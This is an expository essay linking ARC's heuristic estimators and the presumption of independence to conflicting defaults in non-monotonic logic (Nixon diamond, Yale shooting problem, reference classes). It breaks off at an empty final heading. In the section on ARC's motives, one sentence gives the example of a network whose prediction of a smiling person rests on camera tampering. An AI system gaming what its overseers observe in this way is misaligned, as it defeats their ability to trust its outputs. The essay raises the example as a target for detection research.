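# Conflicting heuristic arguments and the multiple-extension problem

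## Default assumptions in logic and in estimation

A heuristic estimator is a proposed kind of algorithm that would take in arguments short of proof and return a best guess at a quantity, such as how many primes of a certain kind lie below a million or how often a piece of software will fail. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The estimator would rely mainly on an assumption that mathematicians and physicists routinely make, that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Logicians working on artificial intelligence studied default assumptions like this in the 1980s and found that the same facts and assumptions could support several incompatible sets of conclusions, with nothing in the logic to favour one set over another. This is called the multiple-extension problem. Heuristic estimators also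 rest on default assumptions, so they may have the same problem.

The standard example of a default, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), is a bird named Tweety. Anyone told that Tweety is a bird will reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. "Birds fly" is a default rule, which allows a conclusion unless something known contradicts it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. A logic in which new information can remove old conclusions is called non-monotonic.

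A default assumption can produce a number as well as a yes or no. In *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, written in the 1980s, Grosof (2013) imagines a carmaker called Neptune, 10% of whose cars break down in their first thousand miles. The axioms of probability allow the breakdown rate for one of its models, the Triton, to be anything between 0 and 1, since Tritons might be the best or the worst cars Neptune makes. Most people would still estimate 10%, because they have no reason to think the model matters. If they later learn that the true figure for Tritons is 5%, they switch to 5%. Grosof argues that the first estimate relied on a default assumption of independence (given that a car is a Neptune, being a Triton has no bearing on breakdowns), and that the known figure overrode this default, just as learning that a bird is a penguin overrides the assumption that it flies.

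### The twin prime estimate

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use the same approach in number theory in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the paper that introduced heuristic estimators. Their example, from the mathematician Terence Tao, concerns the number of twin prime pairs up to some large number N. A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

By the prime number theorem, a random integer x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x+2. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime. Christiano and colleagues therefore apply what they call the presumption of independence, under which the default estimate for the probability of two events both happening is the product of their estimated probabilities when nothing is known about how the events relate. Similarly, for quantities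 in general, the default estimate for the expected value of XY is the expected value of X times that of Y. The estimated probability that x and x+2 are both prime is then 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N such pairs up to N. Christiano and colleagues defend the presumption by arguing that anyone who has to give an estimate has no reason to lean towards a positive or a negative correlation.

In this case there is a reason to correct the estimate, because whether a prime divides x affects whether it divides x+2. Every prime after 2 is odd. If x is odd then x+2 is odd as well, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither x nor x+2, but only one of the three possible remainders of x works, so the true chance is 1/3 and the estimate shrinks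 by a factor of 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it approaches 1 for larger primes. The product of all these factors is about 1.32, which gives the correction of "about 30%". G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed the corrected formula in 1923, according to PrimePages' *twin prime conjecture*, and it remains a conjecture.

The corrected density predicts the number of twin primes well. There are 8,169 twin prime pairs below one million. The raw estimate, N/ln²N, gives 5,239, and the corrected one gives 6,917. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from applying the density of primes at one million to all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common. Adding up the corrected density number by number gives about 8,250.

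The first argument applies unchanged to the pairs (x, x+1). Each number is prime with probability 1/ln N, and no connection between the two has been mentioned, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs of consecutive primes. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. In the terms of the correction above, independence gives a 1/4 chance that both numbers are odd, but the true chance is zero, so the correction factor is zero. The same check on small divisors raises the twin prime estimate by a third and reduces this one to zero, but before the check the two estimates look equally plausible.

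### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be off. The first is chance. The raw estimate gives about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and the 30% correction raises that to roughly one and a half. There are in fact four, the first of them 10,007 and 10,009. Four is on the high side but within the estimate's spread, since a process that yields one and a half pairs on average will yield four or more around 7% of the time.

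A heuristic estimate is also defeasible, meaning that someone may notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. The estimate's spread does not account for this possibility. The expected number of twin primes up to N grows without limit as N grows, so treating the pairs as independent events gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. The same steps gave a probability of 1 in the argument about consecutive primes, and its conclusion was false. These probabilities measure how surprising an outcome would be if no important correlation had been missed, but not how likely it is that one was missed.

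Fermat's last theorem illustrates both kinds of error. Christiano and colleagues estimate how often a sum of two cubes should be a cube. Under the presumption of independence, a³ + b³ = c³ should have infinitely many but sparse solutions, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. This would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the empty search is only suggestive. An algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one settles the question. Further work on the identity shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

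Revisions that large are rare, at least in the cases examined. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the probability of a solution is 2.8%, and each further argument changes it slightly. It falls to 2.3% after a check of one small case, then to 1.4% after discounting solutions that are multiples of smaller ones. It rises to 1.7% because fourth powers and their sums are both more common at the lower end of the range, and to 2.2% because of the remainders fourth powers leave when divided by 5. Checking more small cases soon brings it close to zero. The heuristic also does better than a conjecture Euler made in 1769, that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. It predicts infinitely many sparse solutions, and Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988.

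Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, which then had 105 pages, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They rightly warn against taking the figure too seriously. They were judging their own arguments, and without a formal standard nobody can say how easily one could find an equally persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

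### From proof checker to estimator

The heuristic estimator should provide a formal standard. It is modeled on the proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "proved," "disproved," or, if the proof fails, a question mark. The estimator instead takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments, and it always returns a probability, even when the set is empty. More generally, it takes an expression X that defines a number, along with arguments π₁ to πₙ, and returns a best guess of that number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

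A proof checker needs only one proof because a proof settles whether a statement is true, whereas a heuristic argument leaves the question open. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, neither has made a mistake, and a reader wants a single judgment that takes both into account. The estimator therefore takes a set of arguments as input. If it could handle only one argument at a time, its estimate would depend on whether it was given Alice's or Bob's.

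Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Constants: the estimate for a fixed number c is c, whatever the arguments.
- Linearity: the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that X is at least 0 there is a matching heuristic argument, and once the estimator has that argument its estimate for X stays at or above 0 no matter what else anyone adds.
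- Independence of irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate for X alone.
- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: saying a thing twice, or in a different order, changes nothing.
- The presumption of independence: if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the estimate for X times the estimate for Y.

Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately bad example of an estimator that fails these seemingly modest requirements. Its arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, which is reasonable. But AB is also either 0 or 1, so the estimator gives 1/2 for it as well, where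 the presumption of independence would give 1/4. The estimator also violates linearity. The four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) always add up to 1, because exactly one of the four combinations must hold, but the estimator gives each product 1/2, for a total of 2.

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not claim that the six would be enough. Separately, they want certain estimates to hold up under any further arguments. They mark two of the six properties as informal, the one about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence. Both depend on judging what counts as irrelevant, or as a reason to think two things are related, which is a large part of what the estimator was meant to do. Linearity can be checked by calculation, but two competent mathematicians could disagree about whether a set of arguments contains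 "no reason" to connect X and Y.

### Why ARC wants one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in applying heuristic arguments to neural networks. Developers judge a network mainly by running it on many examples, which works badly for failures too rare to appear in any test. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², for example, would take about 2²⁵⁶ random samples. An estimator that used the network's structure might estimate the probability of such a failure without ever observing one. Christiano and colleagues also want to use heuristic arguments to tell apart the reasons behind a prediction. A network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because there will be one in the room, or because somebody will tamper with the camera, and the output is the same either way. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, a summary by an outside reader, places heuristic arguments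 somewhere between interpretability research, which aims at explanations that humans can follow, and formal verification, which requires certainty. The first use has since taken priority over the second. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan as building a robust estimate of how often a model will cause catastrophe and then training the model to lower that estimate, while work on detecting good behaviour that arises for the wrong reasons is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) puts the odds of reaching the most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete at about 10%.

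### Two sets of presumptions

All of this requires that arguments can be combined. This is easy with twin primes, because the second argument corrects a specific error in the first, the assumption that a certain correlation was absent. Grosof's cars are nearly as easy. Someone with no figures for Triton station wagons could use the 10% for Neptunes or the 5% for Tritons, and the 5% is the sensible choice because it comes from the narrower class.

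But suppose two arguments presume different things independent, neither exposes an error in the other, and neither draws on more specific information. Grosof had already noticed that the builders of expert systems made so many independence assumptions at once that the assumptions sometimes contradicted each other. In default logic, such a conflict splits a theory into several extensions, each a stable and consistent set of conclusions. An estimator, however, has to return one number. Christiano and colleagues accept that it would be "a serious obstacle" to the whole project if some pairs of arguments had no plausible way of merging into a single estimate. The question is whether, if a presumption of independence is a default rule, two sets of presumptions can support different estimates of the same quantity with no reason to prefer either.

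## Conflicting defaults in logic: the Nixon diamond and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians can state exactly when default assumptions conflict, using a system called default logic. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, introduced it in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), a technical report that became a journal article the following year. A default theory has two parts: a set W of facts that the reasoner takes as certain, and a set D of default rules, each of the form

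A : B / C

The default rule A : B / C lets anyone who believes A, and whose beliefs do not rule out B, conclude C. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, call A the prerequisite, B the justification (a rule can have several) and C the consequent. "Birds fly" becomes bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x). If x is a bird and nothing rules out its flying, we may conclude that x flies.

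The difficulty is that a person's beliefs include the conclusions of other default rules. Checking B against the bare facts is too lenient, since two rules could then pass the check and contradict each other. Checking B against the final set of conclusions looks circular, because the final set depends on which rules passed. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set and see whether the guess reproduces itself:

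1. Guess a set E of conclusions.
2. Discard every rule whose justification E contradicts.
3. Treat the remaining rules as ordinary rules of inference (from A, infer C) and derive everything that follows from W.
4. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

Γ(S) is the smallest set of statements that contains W and all logical consequences of its own members, and that contains C whenever it contains the prerequisite A of a rule A : B / C and the justification B is consistent with S. An extension is a fixed point of Γ, meaning a set E for which Γ(E) = E.

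Deriving everything afresh from W excludes unsupported beliefs. Brewka and colleagues consider a theory with no facts and the single rule "if a is consistent, conclude b." Someone who assumed that a is false would hold consistent beliefs and break no rule, because the assumption blocks the only rule. But the assumption fails Reiter's test because, with the rule blocked, nothing is left from which to derive that a is false. The only extension is the one that contains b.

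### The Nixon diamond

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, discuss a man named John who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Later writers replaced John with Richard Nixon, who was both, and the example became known as the Nixon diamond after the shape of its diagram. The two rules are

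Quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : not pacifist(x) / not pacifist(x)

and the facts are that Nixon is a Quaker and that he is a Republican. Reiter proved that every extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of some of the default rules, and whatever follows from these. With two rules there are therefore only four guesses to test.

| Guess: the two facts, plus | Rules that remain | What follows from the facts | Extension? |
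|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | Nixon is a pacifist and is not (a contradiction) | no |
| "Nixon is a pacifist" | the Quaker rule | Nixon is a pacifist | yes |
| "Nixon is not a pacifist" | the Republican rule | Nixon is not a pacifist | yes |
| both statements | neither | only the facts | no |

Each of the two extensions is a coherent set of beliefs, but they contradict each other. The number of extensions can also grow quickly. If ten people are in Nixon's position and their conflicts are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions.

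Rules can conflict without having opposite conclusions. Databases rely on what Reiter called the closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded is false. If an airline's database lists no direct flight from Chicago to Dallas at 5 p.m., we assume there is none. But suppose the database records only that there is a flight at 5 or at 6. One default rule lets us infer that there is no 5 p.m. flight, and another that there is no 6 p.m. flight. We can apply either rule alone, but applying both contradicts the record. The theory therefore has two extensions, one with a flight at 5 and one with a flight at 6. According to Brewka and colleagues, Erik Sandewall had already noticed in 1972 that rules with an "unless" clause could lead to several extensions.

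A default theory can also have no extension. One example is a theory with no facts and the single rule "if it is consistent that the alarm is off, conclude that the alarm is on." If we guess an extension that leaves out "the alarm is on," the rule applies and adds it. If we guess one that includes it, the rule does not apply and nothing else supports it. In both cases the conclusions we derive differ from the guess, so neither guess is an extension.

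This cannot happen with rules like the Quaker and Republican ones, whose justification and consequent are the same. Reiter called these normal defaults and proved that a theory containing only normal defaults always has an extension. He first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults were normal, but he and Criscuolo later retracted this because rules that look normal one at a time can give bad results when combined.

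### Choosing between extensions

Reiter suggested picking one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. This is a form of credulous reasoning, which accepts what holds in at least one extension. The choice of extension is arbitrary, so two people with the same facts and rules can reach opposite conclusions about Nixon without either making a mistake. Accepting everything that holds in some extension is worse, because then we accept both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, also object that Reiter's suggestion is impractical, because there is no general procedure for listing the extensions or isolating one of them. Credulous reasoning makes more sense in tasks such as planning and diagnosis, where each extension is a possible solution and one is enough.

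Skeptical reasoning accepts only what holds in every extension. On whether Nixon is a pacifist, it yields only that he either is or is not, which is true of everyone. John McCarthy, who invented a rival non-monotonic logic called circumscription, thought this was the right result. An early report by Hanks and McDermott had treated the Nixon example as a problem for circumscription. In his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy replied that a large collection of common-sense facts should settle the questions it can and leave the rest open. If Republicans are normally conservative, and Quakers normally affirm instead of swearing oaths, we can still conclude by the same reasoning that Nixon is conservative and that he affirms, even though his pacifism remains undecided.

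McCarthy is right about Nixon, but the skeptical approach works badly when one extension is clearly correct and the other is a mistake, because the mistaken extension then keeps it from accepting the correct one. The approach also requires the option of not answering, but a heuristic estimator must answer.

Skeptical reasoning has another oddity, known as floating conclusions. Suppose Quakers are usually doves on military spending, Republicans are usually hawks, nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and all doves and hawks are politically active. In one extension, Nixon is a politically active dove, and in the other he is a politically active hawk. A skeptical reasoner accepts neither "dove" nor "hawk" but does accept "politically active," which holds in both extensions for incompatible reasons.

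That may be the wrong conclusion. Someone with two opposing influences might well end up with no strong view about military spending, and so might not be politically active. No extension includes this possibility, because each applies as many default rules as it consistently can. Similarly, if one witness saw a tall man steal a painting and another saw a short woman steal it, both accounts imply a theft. But the accounts contradict each other, so at least one witness is unreliable, which is a reason to trust both less. A more cautious skeptic would accept a conclusion only if the same argument supported it in every extension. This avoids floating conclusions, but it also discards some sensible ones, since two witnesses who disagree about the thief may still be right that there was a theft.

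### Priorities and specificity

Another way to resolve the conflict is to rank the rules. In a finite theory of normal defaults, a reasoner can go through the rules in rank order, apply the first one that adds something new without causing a contradiction, and start again from the top until no more rules apply. Each complete ranking produces exactly one extension, and every extension comes from some ranking. If the Republican rule ranks above the Quaker rule, the reasoner concludes that Nixon is not a pacifist.

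A ranking of defaults needs a justification. Legal systems provide one, since a constitution overrides a statute and a later statute usually overrides an earlier one. These two priorities can clash when a new statute conflicts with an old constitutional provision, and lawyers then need a further rule to decide which one prevails. Brewka and colleagues describe a version of default logic in which a reasoner can argue about the priorities as well as apply them, which suits legal reasoning. But there is no accepted reason to rank the Quaker default above the Republican one, or the reverse, so choosing a ranking just to get an answer is as arbitrary as choosing an extension.

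The most natural source of priorities is specificity, the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a rule about a broader one, as with penguins and birds or Grosof's Tritons and Neptunes. Default logic does not include this principle. If W contains the fact that no penguin flies, it blocks the rule that birds fly, and there is only one extension. But if "penguins don't fly" is a default rule, a theory with a penguin has two extensions, and in one of them the penguin flies. Reiter and Criscuolo found the same problem with the rules that university students are typically adults, that adults are typically employed, and that university students are typically not employed, which produce one extension where a given student has a job.

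Reiter and Criscuolo resolved the conflict by rewriting the rule about adults to apply only when it is consistent to assume that the adult is not a student. This works, but someone has to notice the conflict and repair it by hand, and adding a new rule can mean revising old ones. The rewritten rule is also no longer a normal default, so the theory is no longer guaranteed to have an extension. It also loses semi-monotonicity, which ensures that adding normal defaults can enlarge existing extensions but never destroy them. For these reasons, Reiter and Criscuolo called the rewriting "a particularly unpleasant solution" and preferred to keep the rules normal wherever they could.

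Specificity does not resolve the Nixon conflict. Not all Quakers are Republicans and not all Republicans are Quakers, so neither rule covers a narrower class than the other. A rule about Republican Quakers would settle the matter, but the theory has none. A survey of Republican Quakers would provide one. Reiter and Criscuolo wanted no conclusion in this case, so they added an exception to each rule. The Quaker rule does not apply to known Republicans, and the Republican rule does not apply to known Quakers.

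Another of their examples suggests that the form of the rules could not provide a general principle for resolving conflicts. Adults are typically employed, full-time students typically are not, and John is both. These two rules have the same form as the Quaker and Republican rules, and a few full-time students are not adults, so neither class contains the other. Yet people readily conclude that John has no job, presumably because they know why students tend not to work and see that the reason also applies to adult students. Two rules in the form A : B / C do not include this knowledge.

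Reiter and Criscuolo also excluded statements that only report a majority, which an estimator would use as evidence. They distinguished "most voters prefer Carter," which is such a statement, from "most birds fly," which describes a typical bird. They did not treat the statement about voters as a default rule because nobody would assume from it that a particular voter, Maureen, prefers Carter. It is still a good basis for estimating the probability that she does, so the Nixon diamond becomes a different problem once its rules come with percentages.

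### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested these logics on one of the main tasks researchers had hoped they would handle. Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. Everyone assumes he is still awake, but in classical logic this does not follow unless an axiom says that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. A complete theory would need an axiom like this for almost every pair of fact and event. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem.

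McCarthy proposed to solve the problem with a single default, that facts stay true through events unless something abnormal happens. Circumscription then minimizes abnormalities. It considers the models of the axioms (the ways things could be if the axioms are true) and keeps only the minimal ones. A model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model, so circumscription is skeptical in the same sense as before.

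Hanks and McDermott's example has three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. There are four axioms:

- The person is alive at the start.
- The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
- Facts stay true through any event that is not abnormal with respect to them.

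At least one abnormality must occur, because if nothing abnormal happened during the wait, the gun would still be loaded, and the shooting would then be abnormal by the third axiom.

The intended model has exactly one abnormality. The gun stays loaded during the wait, the shot kills the person, and the only fact that fails to persist is that the person is alive. But another model also has exactly one abnormality. In it, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait, and the person survives. Firing an empty gun changes nothing, so the only abnormality is that the gun did not stay loaded.

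Hanks and McDermott report that these are the only two minimal models. A model in which the person dies during the wait, for instance, is not minimal. The gun would still be loaded, so the third axiom would make the shooting abnormal too, and this model would have the intended model's abnormality plus another. Each of the two minimal models has exactly one abnormality, which the other lacks, so counting abnormalities does not favor either model. Circumscription therefore implies that the person is alive when the shot is fired, but does not determine whether the person is alive afterwards.

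This conflict arises from applying a single default, that facts persist, to the gun and to the person at different times. If the gun stays loaded, the person dies, so assuming that either fact persists implies that the other does not. Hanks and McDermott say that making assumptions from the earliest event to the latest produces the intended model, and that working backwards from the end produces the other.

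The problem also arises outside circumscription. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes as extensions in Reiter's default logic and in a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped develop. Changing how the axioms represented time made no difference.

Hanks and McDermott did not regard the two extensions in the Nixon diamond as a fault, and found it hard to imagine what else the logic could conclude. The shooting problem is more damaging because everyone who reads the story expects the person to die. The axioms were a natural way to write the story down, but the logics that were supposed to capture ordinary default reasoning did not yield that conclusion.

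### Repairs

Yoav Shoham's fix was to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. He called these models chronologically minimal. In one model the gun unloads during the wait, and in the other the person dies at the shot. The death happens later than the unloading, so Shoham's criterion selects the intended model.

This principle is reasonable for predicting what will happen next, but it works badly for explaining what has already happened. Suppose a lamp is on when its owner leaves on Friday evening and has burned out by Monday morning. Delaying the abnormality as long as possible means concluding that the bulb failed on Sunday night, though there is no evidence for this. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be sensible to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. McCarthy's notes suggest handling such cases by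 building what is known about durations into the default itself. For example, the default for night would be that it lasts until dawn.

Vladimir Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimizes abnormalities one at a time in an order that the axioms specify. An order that starts with the earliest events gives the intended answer. Hanks and McDermott complained that this defeated the purpose of circumscription, which was meant to be a simple addition to logic that worked for any problem. They wrote that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," because someone now had to decide which conclusions were right and then write an ordering that produced them.

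The complaint is fair about the ordering, but according to McCarthy, Lifschitz devised the method for a similar example about moving blocks, not for the shooting problem. This is some evidence that the method is general, although both examples are about how things change over time.

McCarthy thought the fault might be in the axioms instead of the logic, and suggested stating causes explicitly in them. Lifschitz worked out such axioms, which McCarthy included as an appendix to a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Lifschitz's approach assumes as few causal laws as possible, instead of as few abnormal events. Under one law, shooting a loaded gun causes death. That law holds whether or not the gun is loaded, so a model in which the gun becomes unloaded still includes it. The unwanted model also needs a law under which waiting unloads guns, so it is no longer minimal.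 This repair is better than Shoham's because it identifies what was wrong with the unwanted model, namely that the gun became unloaded without a cause. But someone has to write down the relevant causes.

Reiter later removed the default from this kind of reasoning. For each fact, his approach lists every action that can make it true or false. The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or when it was loaded before and the action did not unload it. If waiting is not on the list of actions that unload guns, it follows by ordinary deduction that the gun stays loaded through the wait, and there is only one outcome. The modeler now makes the default assumption, before the deduction begins, that the list is complete. This assumption is easy to make in a four-line story but hard to make about a real gun, because a real gun can jam, leak or be stolen.

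By the end of the decade there were so many proposals that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, found it "difficult to imagine what another one can contribute." Their own proposal was that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

These repairs are more general than Hanks and McDermott allowed, since several of them handle whole classes of problems about actions and their effects. But they all rely on the structure of time and causation, so they don't provide a domain-independent way to choose between extensions. None applies to the airline database or to the Nixon diamond, which involves no events or causes.

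### The dispute over logic

McDermott concluded that the problem went well beyond one example. In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), he argued that researchers had made little progress in formalizing common sense because they wrongly assumed that much of human reasoning is deduction, or close to it. Reichgelt (1987) pointed out in a review that this criticism applied to McDermott's own earlier work, which had also tried to put common sense into logic. The journal published several replies along with the essay.

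McCarthy was not persuaded. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he pointed out that formal non-monotonic reasoning was less than ten years old and that his own group had already produced two systems that solved the shooting problem. He said it had been solved "in a few months in a quite general way," though he allowed that McDermott might find a harder problem that would take years. He had made a more careful objection when he first read Hanks and McDermott's work, writing that a definite negative conclusion would require finding some general property of the reasoning that logic-based systems lack. Researchers had done this once before, when they discovered that common-sense reasoning was non-monotonic and that every existing logic was monotonic, but the shooting problem alone was not enough evidence for a second such conclusion.

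Jon Doyle, who had developed non-monotonic logic with McDermott, agreed with much of the critique but not with its pessimism. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that drawing an inference is an action, and should be judged by whether it is rational given what the person believes and wants. On this view, a default rule is a preference for making a certain assumption. It is normal for preferences to conflict, and there is no reason to expect logic to settle which should win.

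McCarthy seems to have been right about the shooting problem, and McDermott's general conclusion was too strong for the evidence he had. But the repairs also support part of what Hanks and McDermott said. In each case, knowledge about time or causes determined the result, which was then expressed in the logic. Doyle's account explains why this knowledge was needed, because if defaults are preferences, choosing between extensions requires a further preference that somebody has to supply.

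### The cost of checking for conflicts

McDermott also objected that non-monotonic logics are uncomputable. In classical first-order logic, a program can eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. No program can do the same in first-order default logic.

The situation is better in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by "and," "or" and "not." Here a program can always find the answer, but may need a very long time. Georg Gottlob worked out how hard the problem is in 1992, and Brewka and colleagues summarize the results using standard complexity classes:

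- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Whether some set of conditions can all be true at once is an example, since one way of making them true is enough.
- coNP contains the problems for which a "no" has such evidence. Whether a conclusion follows from some premises is an example, since one counterexample is enough.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems a computer could solve by making a lucky guess and then checking it with the help of a device that instantly answers any question in NP.
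- Π₂ᵖ contains the problems that become Σ₂ᵖ problems when "yes" and "no" change places.

Deciding whether a statement holds in at least one extension is a Σ₂ᵖ problem. One can guess which default rules apply, then check the guess by testing whether various statements are consistent or follow from others, and each of those tests is itself an NP or coNP problem. Deciding whether a statement holds in every extension is a Π₂ᵖ problem, because the answer is no when some extension lacks the statement, and deciding whether such an extension exists is a Σ₂ᵖ problem. Both problems are complete for their classes, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in them. Deciding whether a theory has any extension is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

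In propositional logic, default reasoning is therefore almost certainly harder than classical reasoning, and a better theorem prover would not change that. Brewka and colleagues write that even if classical deduction took no time, finding the right combination of rules would be as hard as an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. With n default rules there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method always avoids trying a large share of them.

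A proof checker can also verify a proof line by line without looking at anything outside it, whereas a default reasoner may have to examine every rule in the theory, including rules that seem unrelated to the question. For example, the rule about the alarm has no connection to Nixon, but adding it to the Nixon diamond prevents any guess from reproducing itself, so the combined theory has no extensions. Credulous reasoning then accepts nothing about Nixon, not even that he is a Quaker, and skeptical reasoning accepts everything, since any statement holds in all of zero extensions. Christiano and colleagues require that adding an irrelevant argument leave an estimate unchanged. Default logic violates the corresponding requirement for conclusions, at least when the rules are not all normal.

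### Two kinds of conflict

The Nixon diamond and the Yale shooting problem each produce two extensions, and the logic provides no basis for preferring either. Telling the cases apart takes a judgment from outside the logic about whether one answer is better. A well-informed person asked about Nixon would favor neither answer and would want more facts. More facts would not help with the shooting problem, because the story already contains enough information for a reader to conclude that the person dies, yet the logic does not select that answer.

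An estimator could face either kind of conflict, and the two need different tests. When no answer is favored, an estimate isn't wrong just because another was possible, but we can check whether it is a sensible compromise and whether it would change if the same arguments came in a different order. When one answer is favored, the test is whether the estimator finds it. Mathematics is a good place to look for conflicts of this second kind, because we can often calculate the true value and compare it with the estimate.

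## The Nixon diamond with probabilities

A natural reply to the Nixon diamond is that the conflict arises only because the rules are all-or-nothing: they can conclude that Nixon is a pacifist or that he is not, but nothing in between. Suppose instead that 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists (the figures are invented). An estimator could combine these into a single intermediate probability that Nixon is a pacifist, and would never have to choose an extension.

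These percentages put almost no limit on the share of pacifists among people who belong to both groups. For example, there might be 1,000 Quakers and 1,000 Republicans, with 100 people in both groups. Then 900 Quakers and 200 Republicans are pacifists, so all 100 could be pacifists. But 100 Quakers and 800 Republicans are not pacifists, so it is also possible that none of the 100 are. A larger overlap would narrow the range (with 300 people in both groups, exactly 200 of them would have to be pacifists), but the two percentages don't determine the size of the overlap.

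### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any person or event belongs to many classes, a trait is more common in some than in others, and it is unclear which frequency to use as the probability for the individual. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, 1996). This is the specificity principle again, and it works for penguins. For Nixon the narrowest class is Quaker Republicans, and nobody has surveyed them. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such a case and that the only remedy was to gather data on people who belong to both classes.

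Even where one class is clearly narrower, the rule needs restrictions. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice. But Eric also belongs to the narrower class of himself and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis. Almost nobody in that class has hepatitis, so the rule would put his chance of hepatitis near zero.

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, developed the most elaborate rules for choosing a class. *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg 1991) treats finding the correct class as the central problem. In his system, we use the narrower class unless the statistics about it are vague. If 70% to 80% of birds chirp, and we know only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do, then under his strength rule we use the figure for birds, because it is more precise and the figure for magpies does not contradict it.

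Neither rule helps when the classes merely overlap. Suppose Fred has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease. Kyburg's system puts his risk at 15%. If we then learn that Fred smokes heavily and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, the system returns the interval from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues object that someone with conflicting evidence still has to act and needs guidance. This objection is even stronger for a heuristic estimator.

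Kyburg later changed his approach. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1991) acknowledges that conflicting classes had been a problem for the system and describes his newer proposal, which is to return a narrow interval that covers the conflicting intervals. For Nixon, it would run from 20% to 90%. Even this interval assumes that the share among people in both groups lies between those two figures, but the true share among the 100 people above could be 0% or 100%.

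Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for the other main interpretations of probability as well as for Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies. These include the interpretation that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. Some versions of these interpretations escape the problem, but only by constraining probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should use them as a guide. Hájek holds that every probability is conditional. Nixon's probability of being a pacifist is 0.9 given that he is a Quaker and 0.2 given that he is a Republican. These do not contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to rely on.

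### Merging the two figures

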